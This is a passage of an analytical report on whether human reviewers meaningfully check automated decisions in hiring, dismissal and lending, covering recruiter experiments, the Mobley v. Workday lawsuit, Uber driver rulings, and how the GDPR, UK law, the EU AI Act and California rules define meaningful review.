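Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that buying a better tool can backfire for an employer, because people put in less effort as the software improves.

In his model, a candidate is either suitable or unsuitable, and the AI gives a signal from which the recruiter works out the probability P that the candidate is suitable. The recruiter can act on that probability or check the candidate properly, which always gives the right answer but reduces the recruiter's payoff by C. A right decision has a payoff of 1, so hiring without checking has an expected payoff of P, and rejecting without checking has an expected payoff of 1 − P. Checking has a payoff of 1 − C, so it is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C. A more accurate AI pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so fewer candidates fall in that range.

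The table applies his formulas to a case where half the candidates are suitable and C is 0.1.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

With a useless AI, the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. As the AI improves from 75% to 85%, he checks so many fewer candidates that final errors increase. They fall again only when the AI is good enough to make up for the missing checks. Checking less is rational for him, since he saves more effort than he loses in wrong decisions. But the result assumes that a check always finds the right answer. If checks are unreliable, doing fewer of them may do no harm.

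Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. He paid them their usual rates plus a bonus for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI were told roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The results below come from the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

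| AI the recruiter saw | AI alone | Recruiter's accuracy | How often he followed it | Time per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| "Bad" | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| "Good" | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The recruiters with the bad AI took longer than those with the good AI, as the model predicts, though they did not open significantly more of each application. They were only one percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference is clearer only on a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiter's confidence, and even there it is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The experiment is decent evidence that people spend less time when the software is better, but only weak evidence that they then decide worse.

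Popular accounts have gone further than this. On the plain measure, recruiters with the good AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying they made worse ones.

Collins thinks the more important comparison is between the recruiters' decisions and the AI's own recommendations. The good AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right 74.4% of the time. They created about 11 more errors than they corrected per 100 applications, so their review failed the net-correction standard. With the bad AI, they created about as many errors as they corrected. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

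His point also makes the experiment seem to be more about algorithm aversion than inattention. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew it had been right in more than 99% of past cases, but they still departed from it about 15% of the time. Most of the lost accuracy in the good and perfect groups came from people trusting the software too little, which is nearly the opposite of relying on it without paying attention.

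Collins doubts that the difference between good and bad AI would hold up in a repeat of the experiment, although he is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort. The recruiters' instructions varied in tone as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the bad one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Nobody can tell whether they reacted to the tone or the accuracy figure.

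His advice to remove the recruiters is convincing when the task has one measurable answer and the reviewer has no information that the software lacks. Few employers are in that position. Their recruiters can ask candidates about things that aren't in the software's data, and employers can't tell whether their tool is right 85% of the time or 60%, because they see only the work of the people they hire.

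### Warnings and the feeling of control

The simplest way to get people to check more is to tell them to. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two written instructions on 93 people, 90% of them students. Participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise their academic title. These errors were visible only on the more detailed pages.

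One group read a warning that similar systems had made errors and that they should verify the ratings. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. A control group read neither text. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 of the more detailed pages, compared with eight in the control group. In the second, they spent about twice as long as the control group on transcripts of the applicants' chatbot interviews. The text about responsibility made no significant difference.

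However, more checking did not lead to better choices. The warned group picked an average of 4.4 of the five right applicants in both tasks, while the control group picked 4.1 in one and 4.5 in the other. Neither difference was significant. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly, 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7, so an employer who judged the warning by how diligent and confident staff felt would have thought it worked.

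The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group got more than four out of five right. Participants who opened more detailed pages chose better, so checking may well help, although careful people might both check more and choose better. Kupfer and colleagues tested only a few sentences of instruction, and a full course in which people see the system's errors might do more.

Recruiters may also overlook how much the software has shaped the evidence before any recommendation appears. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but they were using AI to define job qualifications, write interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said.

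A reviewer will struggle to catch the software's mistakes if the software also wrote the file he relies on. Suppose a candidate says in an interview that she managed a team of 12, and the AI's summary leaves this out. A recruiter who carefully compares the summary with the job's requirements will still conclude that she has no management experience. To catch the error, he would have to go back to the recording, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

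Many of the recruiters had not freely chosen to work this way. They described instructions from senior managers, pressure to be more productive, and large numbers of applications that candidates had written with AI. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills they would need to question the software. The group was small, most of its members were found through LinkedIn, and all of them already used such tools, so their accounts can't show how common the problem is. The accounts do suggest that reviewers' sense of being in charge is poor evidence that they actually control the decision.

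### "The employer decides": *Mobley v. Workday*

A central question in a current American lawsuit is whether recruiters are in charge. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and every one turned him down. *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, in the Financial Express, reports that he began to suspect automation when a rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend night. The hour is weak evidence of automation, since an employer can schedule emails about decisions that a person made earlier.

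In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He argues that its tools disadvantage older, Black and disabled applicants, whether or not anyone intended this. Workday replies that it sells software and does not reject applicants. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, and the company says its technology assesses only qualifications. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent, meaning that they had handed it part of their hiring.

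In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026 she refused most of Workday's request to dismiss the amended lawsuit, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Claims under California's discrimination law and the federal disability law went ahead, including one that the software penalises gaps in employment, which can be a sign of illness. Many of the applicants and jobs were outside California, but the judge accepted for now that the state's law applies because the plaintiffs say Workday designs, trains and runs the tools from its headquarters there, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

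Workday cites human review as part of its defence in its latest filings. On 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Customers have to switch these features on. Workday says 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had done so and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups.

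That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence. Applicants' stories would look much the same even if the software made rejection considerably more likely for some of them. Finding out whether it does would require comparing rejection rates between similar applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not done this for age because the data the parties exchanged do not include applicants' ages.

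Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, objects to the argument that the employer decides. In her view, when a process is built for speed and reviewers see a recommendation without the reasoning behind it, they can approve the result but have little practical chance to refuse it. The record then shows that a person made the decision, but not whether they had any alternative. She thinks companies point to the software or to the person depending on which suits them.

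This is fair as a warning, but whether it describes Workday's customers is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between applicants for the same job. If managers behave as the ICO found in Britain, the employer decides about applicants near the top of the list, but the ranking effectively determines the outcome for those at the bottom. The people suing are from the bottom of the list. Both of Workday's requests go to a hearing on 9 March 2027.

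### Dismissal

Human review has a better chance of catching errors in dismissals than in hiring. An employer dismisses far fewer workers than the number of job applicants it rejects, and it already has a record of those workers' performance. The reason for a dismissal is often a past event that someone can investigate, and the reviewer can ask the worker about it.

Ride-hailing companies have not always used these advantages. Uber closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged signs of fraud. It said that specialist staff had investigated the cases by hand and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept it in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic or, among other things, that they had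 talked to the drivers first.

A second signature adds little if both people look at the same flag. Suppose software flags a driver for repeatedly accepting and then cancelling trips, when his phone was actually losing its connection. Two employees who read the same trip log will probably reach the same wrong conclusion, and adding more reviewers wouldn't help. Calling the driver might reveal the connection problem.

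On the same day, the same court ruled that Ola, another ride-hailing company, was making automated decisions when its system deducted money from drivers' earnings. It ordered Ola to explain the main factors behind those decisions. Drivers can lose a good deal of income through such deductions without being dismissed, so a rule that covered only dismissals would miss many important decisions.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further than the court could. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account, or any decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's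 rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing so. As far as formal punishment goes, this addresses the problem of the benefits clerk for whom agreeing with the software was always safer. A manager could still treat someone with a high override rate badly in informal ways. Two weeks is also a long wait for a driver with no other income.

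In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing workers by AI alone. Its governor had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar ban in October 2025. Such bans are easiest to apply when no person was involved, but in the Uber case people were involved, and the dispute was over whether they had done anything.

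## What do laws count as meaningful review?

Uber told the Amsterdam courts that its staff had examined the flagged drivers' cases, but the Court of Appeal still treated the decisions as automated. Other organisations could face the same dispute, because several laws treat a decision differently if a person was meaningfully involved. The most relevant for credit, benefits and work are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's version of it, the EU AI Act and California's privacy regulations. Under all four, a reviewer is expected to be able to change the result. None sets a minimum time per case or requires evidence that reviewers catch errors.

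### Which rules apply, and from when?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The main official interpretation is still the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018. The European Commission has since proposed to loosen the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states then dropped the proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

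The UK has already made a change of this kind by replacing its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Most of the reforms took effect on 5 February 2026. British organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide certain safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The ICO consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported in August that the final guidance was due that summer, but no final version seems to have appeared by early November. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The Information Commission is now responsible for both the guidance and the code. It took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information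 Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including most software that scores consumers' creditworthiness, assesses entitlement to public benefits or screens job applicants. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to delay them, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes. The duties for these uses now apply from 2 December 2027.

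California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on such use. Those rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They do not apply to public agencies. They also exclude much bank lending, because the state's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers.

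### The tests compared

| Element | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK draft guidance | EU AI Act | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision | To disregard, override or reverse the output | To make or change the decision |
| Competence | Enough to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Understanding of its limits, and awareness of automation bias | Ability to interpret and use the output |
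| Data | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | Means to interpret the output | The output and any other relevant information |
| Timing | Organisation records the stage | Before the decision takes effect | While the system is in use | In making the decision |
| Each case | Routine approval does not count | Every decision; spot checks are not enough | Not required for these uses | Review and analysis for the decision |

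Reviewers can have formal authority to override a decision but be unable to use it in practice. In 2019, the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the software, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

The AI Act is the only one of the four laws to name automation bias. The company that builds the system must supply it in a way that lets overseers stay aware of this tendency. The organisation that uses the system must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An on-screen warning would be weak protection, though a developer might argue that it is enough to meet the first duty. The warning tested by Kupfer and colleagues made people check more but did not improve their choices.

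The requirements on data would disqualify a reviewer who sees only a score of 612, a threshold of 620 and the word "decline", but they differ on how much more the reviewer needs. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* quotes the EU guidelines as exempting a recommendation if the reviewer "takes account of other factors in making the final decision". This comes close to requiring private information, the main thing a reviewer can add to an accurate score. Under the UK draft, the reviewer should consider the data on which the decision was based. In the loan example, that would include the bureau's file with its blank credit limit, but not necessarily the card statement that shows the limit.

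The UK draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is the clearest about timing. For automated decision-making (ADM), a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision. A bank that sends refusals immediately and reviews the files the next morning has therefore made automated decisions, however careful the review. Under the AI Act, by contrast, it may be enough for somebody to monitor the system while it runs and step in when necessary.

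The UK draft also requires meaningful involvement in every case. In the example of ten reviewers with 10,000 refusals a month, full checks of a random 2,400 files found 72 errors, and quick checks of all 10,000 found 75. If the bank chooses the full checks, the other 7,600 refusals are solely automated. If it chooses the quick checks, it can at least argue that a person considered every applicant. It could make the same argument if the quick checks found only 50 errors, so the plan that better complies with the rule can be the one that corrects fewer decisions. There is still a reason to require involvement in every case, because each applicant has rights of her own and a check on someone else's file does nothing for her.

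### What about time and results?

Cigna's alleged 1.2 seconds per claim would presumably fail all of these tests. It is much harder to say whether 7.2 minutes per loan refusal would pass. The ICO's recruitment report found that employers could not consistently show how they had stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied. But the ICO's draft guidance does not specify a review time or a maximum caseload, or ask organisations to show that they have enough staff hours for their cases. The AI Act requires employers to give overseers the "necessary support", which might include time. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further and requires enough staff, but it covers only platform workers.

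A fixed minimum time per review would be crude, since a missing document takes less time to spot than a misjudged career history. A regulator could instead require each organisation to state how long a proper check takes, how many cases it has and how many hours its reviewers have, so that anyone could work out whether those hours are enough.

The laws require even less evidence of results. The closest thing to such a requirement is the ICO's 2019 position that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they made a genuine assessment. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* covers the same series of posts, in which the regulator warned that a system could become solely automated once reviewers stopped questioning it. Routine agreement is a useful warning sign, but the rate of agreement can't show whether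 a review works, since a perfect reviewer and one who changes a few results at random may agree with the software equally often.

The UK draft also tells organisations to record how a person was involved. Such a record may show that the reviewer opened the file, but not that they would have noticed a blank field in it. For reviews that people request after a decision, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends monitoring the outcomes, because frequent changes may mean that the software has a problem. But if the reviewer never changes a decision, the organisation can't tell from the outcomes whether the software is working well or the reviewer has stopped checking.

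Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. It sets no detection rate and no test for reviewers, though a regulator might one day interpret "effectively" as requiring proof that oversight works. California asks for evidence in one situation, but about the software rather than the reviewers. An employer does not have to let job applicants opt out of automated hiring decisions if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the work, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

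A bank could therefore satisfy every element in the table even if its reviewers miss 85% of the wrong refusals. The tests cover the conditions that make it possible to find an error, but they don't measure whether reviewers find any.

### The reward for adding a reviewer

In data protection law, these tests set a standard for review and also determine whether the stricter rules apply at all, so an organisation can avoid those rules by adding a person to the process.

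Companies gain the most from adding a human reviewer under the GDPR, which otherwise prohibits most fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending and deactivating drivers automatically. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and Uber has appealed. The fine would give other companies a strong reason to put an employee into their own decision process.

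A British organisation gains less from meaningful human involvement, because it may automate the decision anyway. Without that involvement, it must provide four safeguards: tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, give them human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result.

To compare how much time reviews might take, suppose again that at the invented bank a proper check takes 30 minutes, 6% of the 10,000 refused applicants would ask for a review, and confirming a refusal without reading takes ten seconds.

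| What the bank does each month | Reviewer hours | Position under the UK draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks every refusal properly | 5,000 | Outside the regime |
| Automates refusals and reviews on request | 300 | Inside it, with safeguards |
| Has a person click "confirm" on every refusal | 28 | Inside it, but looks as if it were outside |

The second plan would also give the bank other work, such as explaining its decisions. An honest bank would probably still choose it over the first plan, but a bank that did not expect an inspection could save most of the 300 hours with the third.

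The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, made a similar complaint in its comments on the draft. EPIC (2026) fears a loophole in which a person presses a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions. The draft formally closes that loophole, because the ICO treats rubber-stamped decisions as solely automated, but someone still has to detect the rubber-stamping. An applicant who receives a refusal letter from a bank cannot tell whether its author spent half an hour or ten seconds on her file.

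Most of the available figures are self-reported by organisations. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft guidance's likely effects, cites a survey in which only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of larger firms, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" rather than automated decision-making. In another survey, 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output and 67% said they checked it significantly, but neither figure measures how many errors they found.

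A reviewer in name only can leave an applicant worse off than no reviewer. If the bank admits that software refused her, these rules entitle her to an explanation and let her ask for a person to look at her case. If the bank claims that an employee decided, it will probably offer her neither, and she has to dispute that claim before she can dispute the refusal. For loans in the EU, the SCHUFA judgment and the new consumer credit rules close much of this gap.

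The AI Act creates less of an incentive to add a reviewer for show, because an employer cannot escape the duties for high-risk tools by having a manager sign the result. The Act exempts some minor tools on its high-risk list from those duties, but never one that profiles individuals. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that recruitment and performance software may count as high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision.

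### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green thinks the problem is more fundamental than nominal reviewers. His 2022 journal article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies on how people should oversee government software. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override the software, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

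He objects first that, on his reading of the evidence, people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and their overrides are often wrong or biased. He also objects that the policies do harm by giving false assurance when officials can't catch an algorithm's errors. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty or controversial system by promising that an official will make the final decision, and so adopt software that it could not have defended on its merits.

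The first claim is too sweeping. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County partly corrected faulty scores, and loan evaluators at a real lender made better overrides when they could see the algorithm's reasons. But the objection about false assurance needs only the weaker premise that oversight often fails and that people cannot tell from a written policy when it does. For example, an official decided every claim flagged by the Dutch childcare-benefit model, and a member of parliament who read a description of the process would have found it reassuring.

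Green proposes making the institution responsible for oversight instead of the individual official. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. If no such evidence existed, the agency would have to test the arrangement first. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after a democratic process had approved it.

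Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof. Under most current rules, an agency may assume that its human review works until someone shows otherwise. The AI Act moves slightly toward Green's approach. Before first using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and lenders will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their human oversight. They must send the results to a regulator, but a description is not evidence that the oversight works, and nobody has to approve the system.

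The proposal holds software to a standard that the existing process may never have met. If officials working without a score wrongly refuse 10% of claims, and the new system with reviewers would wrongly refuse 6%, a long approval process delays an improvement. Agencies could reduce this problem by submitting the current process's error rate along with the evidence for the new one. Public approval also suits government better than private lending, where companies would object to publishing how their systems work, but proof that reviewers can do their job would be equally useful in both.

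### Who takes the blame?

Adding a reviewer also adds someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M.C. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its owners. One of her examples is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots' mistakes got most of the attention, although years of reliable automation had given pilots little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

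A loan officer is in a similar but less dramatic position. The bank chose the software, set the threshold and gave him 7.2 minutes per file, but his name is on the refusal. The legal tests may make things harder for him. Once the bank has trained him and given him written authority to override the software, it can say he had everything he needed, even though he lacked time, which the tests don't mention. Green makes the related point that oversight policies shift responsibility from agency leaders and software vendors to front-line staff.

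Fines under the GDPR normally fall on the organisation. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, fined Uber rather than the employees who ran its systems. The main risk for reviewers is that a manager disciplines them for missing an error that their workload made almost impossible to find. A record of how long they had and what their screens showed would give them a defence.

### Is review worth having if it adds little accuracy?

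Green's argument concerns how well people correct algorithms, but review can also give the applicant a hearing and make somebody answerable for the decision. Research on procedural justice, notably by the psychologist Tom Tyler, has found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they have been able to give their side. This is a benefit, but a pleasant conversation might also persuade someone to accept a wrong refusal that she should have challenged.

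EPIC concedes that human reviewers make mistakes and have biases, but argues that a person is answerable because they can explain their reasoning and bear clear liability. This answers Elish only if the person had real control. The argument is stronger for a senior manager who approved the system and its staffing than for a clerk working through a queue of cases.

These are good reasons to keep people involved, but routine confirmation gives the applicant no hearing or explanation. An appeal can provide both, and it can correct more errors because the applicant often knows what the software got wrong. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* describes the EU standard as a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The UK draft similarly requires the reviewer to consider her evidence,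 and gives the organisation one month to act on her request, or up to three months in complex cases.

Suppose the bank automates all 10,000 refusals, of which 500 are wrong, and 600 applicants appeal. If the bank tells applicants only that they did not meet its criteria, those wrongly refused may be no more likely to appeal than anyone else, in which case only about 30 of the errors would reach a reviewer. But if its letters list the figures the software used, the applicant with the missing credit limit can see the mistake. Suppose that 30% of the wrongly refused applicants then appeal with documents, and that reviewers correct 90% of those errors. The reviewers would correct 135 errors in 300 hours, whereas quick checks of every refusal corrected 75 in 1,200 hours.

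The appeal would still leave 365 wrong refusals in place, mostly of people who never complained. Michigan's unemployment agency showed how large that group can be. EPIC also thinks the ICO underestimates the burden an appeal puts on the applicant, who has to learn the procedure, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support. The bank could partly make up for these problems by using the 900 hours it saved to check the refusals most likely to be wrong. Mistakes are harder for an employer to correct, because someone else may have the job by the time a rejected candidate wins her appeal.

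## How can review be made to catch errors, and how can that be measured?

A bank can pass every legal test of meaningful review while its reviewers miss most of the wrong refusals. It could try to catch more of them by changing the order in which reviewers see information, prompting reviewers to think, asking them for reasons, or choosing more carefully which files they review. These changes take time and the evidence for some of them is limited, so the bank would also need to measure whether they work.

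### Judging the file before seeing the score

Reviewers usually see the software's result first and then confirm or change it. That result can become an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. If reviewers record their own decisions before seeing the result, it can't influence those initial decisions.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high in three criminal cases. Participants read witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants gave their rating before seeing the AI's, and the rest gave it afterwards.

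In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. The people who judged first then saw the rating too, and had to confirm or change their answer. After that step only 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright, but another 67 settled on "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result: when the AI was wrong, people who judged first gave better initial answers, but their final answers were no more accurate than the other group's.

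The reviewer's first judgement is still useful if the organisation keeps it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person should settle any disagreement between the reviewer and the software. They did not test this, and their participants were laypeople using an AI that was wrong a third of the time. Judging first also has a drawback, because reviewers must do without the AI's rating even when it is right. In the first experiment, people who had not yet seen the rating did worse on the two cases that the AI got right, although the second experiment did not confirm this.

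The extra time needed to record a first decision depends on whether the reviewer would have read the file anyway. If it adds two minutes to each full check, the bank's ten reviewers can complete 2,250 checks a month instead of 2,400. If a colleague then spends 30 minutes on each disagreement, and one file in ten produces one, the number falls to about 2,060, which is still a modest reduction. But a reviewer who has only 7.2 minutes per file can't form a proper opinion of his own, so asking for one first would achieve little.

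### Prompts that make people stop and think

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts people who would otherwise accept the first plausible answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Others make people wait for the software's recommendation or require them to explain why it might be wrong.

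Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several versions online and analysed answers from 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

| Right ingredient identified | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
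| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered just under half of the accuracy that people lost by following wrong advice. They made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which implies that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with a forcing step (roughly 67%) than without one (72%). The experiment does not establish that this loss is real, but if it is, it would matter more with a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong once in 20 cases instead of once in four, the forcing steps would have fewer errors to correct, and the loss would apply to more cases.

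On the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison* notes that the most effective versions tend to frustrate users. Forcing can also fail entirely in professional decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

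More thinking may not help reviewers who have nothing new to consider. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and let them consult a language model that was right 75% of the time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not their accuracy overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

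A prompt to check a specific fact is therefore more promising than a prompt to "think again". The bank could add a question to the reviewers' screen, such as "Is there a credit limit on file for every card?" If each answer takes 30 seconds, checking 10,000 refusals would take 83 of the team's 1,200 hours a month. Reviewers would catch the missing limit in the loan example, but not errors that nobody had thought to ask about.

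General warnings and training are less certain to work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. Kupfer and colleagues found that a warning made people check more but not choose better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent.

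### Requiring reasons for agreeing

Catalan prisons use a system called RisCanvi to predict reoffending. As at the bank, disagreeing with the system is harder than agreeing. According to Agudo and colleagues, a second person must approve any change to its rating, and officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The extra step may not be the main cause of this low rate, but it gives officials a reason to leave a doubtful rating unchanged.

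An organisation could remove the imbalance by asking for a reason whether the reviewer confirms or overturns a decision. If each reason takes two minutes, justifying 10,000 confirmed refusals would take 333 hours, more than a quarter of the bank's review time. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of the files would cut this to 33 hours. If the request came only after the reviewer had decided, he would still have to be ready to justify any of his decisions.

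If reviewers are asked only "Why do you agree?", they will soon paste the same sentence into every file. It would be better to ask which figure they checked and which document they compared it with, because an auditor can verify the answer. *An Experimental Comparison* lists giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the steps that have reduced overreliance, but the experiments described above did not test this step separately. The main argument for it is that reviewers have less incentive to confirm a doubtful result if confirming it takes as much work as overriding it.

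### Which files should go to a person?

Choosing better which cases to review can catch more errors without adding time to any check. The simplest rule is to refer the cases where the software's predictions are least certain. But the reviewer may be just as unsure about those cases, so the rule can use up review time without correcting anything. *Learning to defer* methods compare how likely the software and the reviewer are to be right, and refer a case only if the reviewer is more likely to be.

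The invented figures below show why this matters when time is short.

| Kind of refusal | Software wrong | Reviewer wrong after checking | Minutes per check | Net errors corrected per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit limit missing | 30% | 5% | 15 | 1.0 |
| Applicant explains a stay in hospital | 25% | 15% | 30 | 0.2 |
| Score near the threshold, nothing unusual | 40% | 40% | 30 | 0 |
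| Score far below the threshold, complete file | 2% | 4% | 30 | −0.04 |

The software is least reliable on the third kind of file, where the reviewer makes no net improvement. The bank should review files with missing limits first, then spend any remaining hours on applicants with something to explain. In both kinds of file, the reviewer can obtain private information.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) automate this choice for teams that review possible fraud. One model predicts whether a transaction is fraudulent, and another predicts how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A third component divides up the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of mistakes, without giving anyone more cases than they can handle. The system can adjust to who is at work that day, and it can learn from past cases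 that were each decided by only one analyst.

In tests, this method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. But the nine analysts were computer simulations, which don't get tired or defer to a score, so real teams might gain more or less. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

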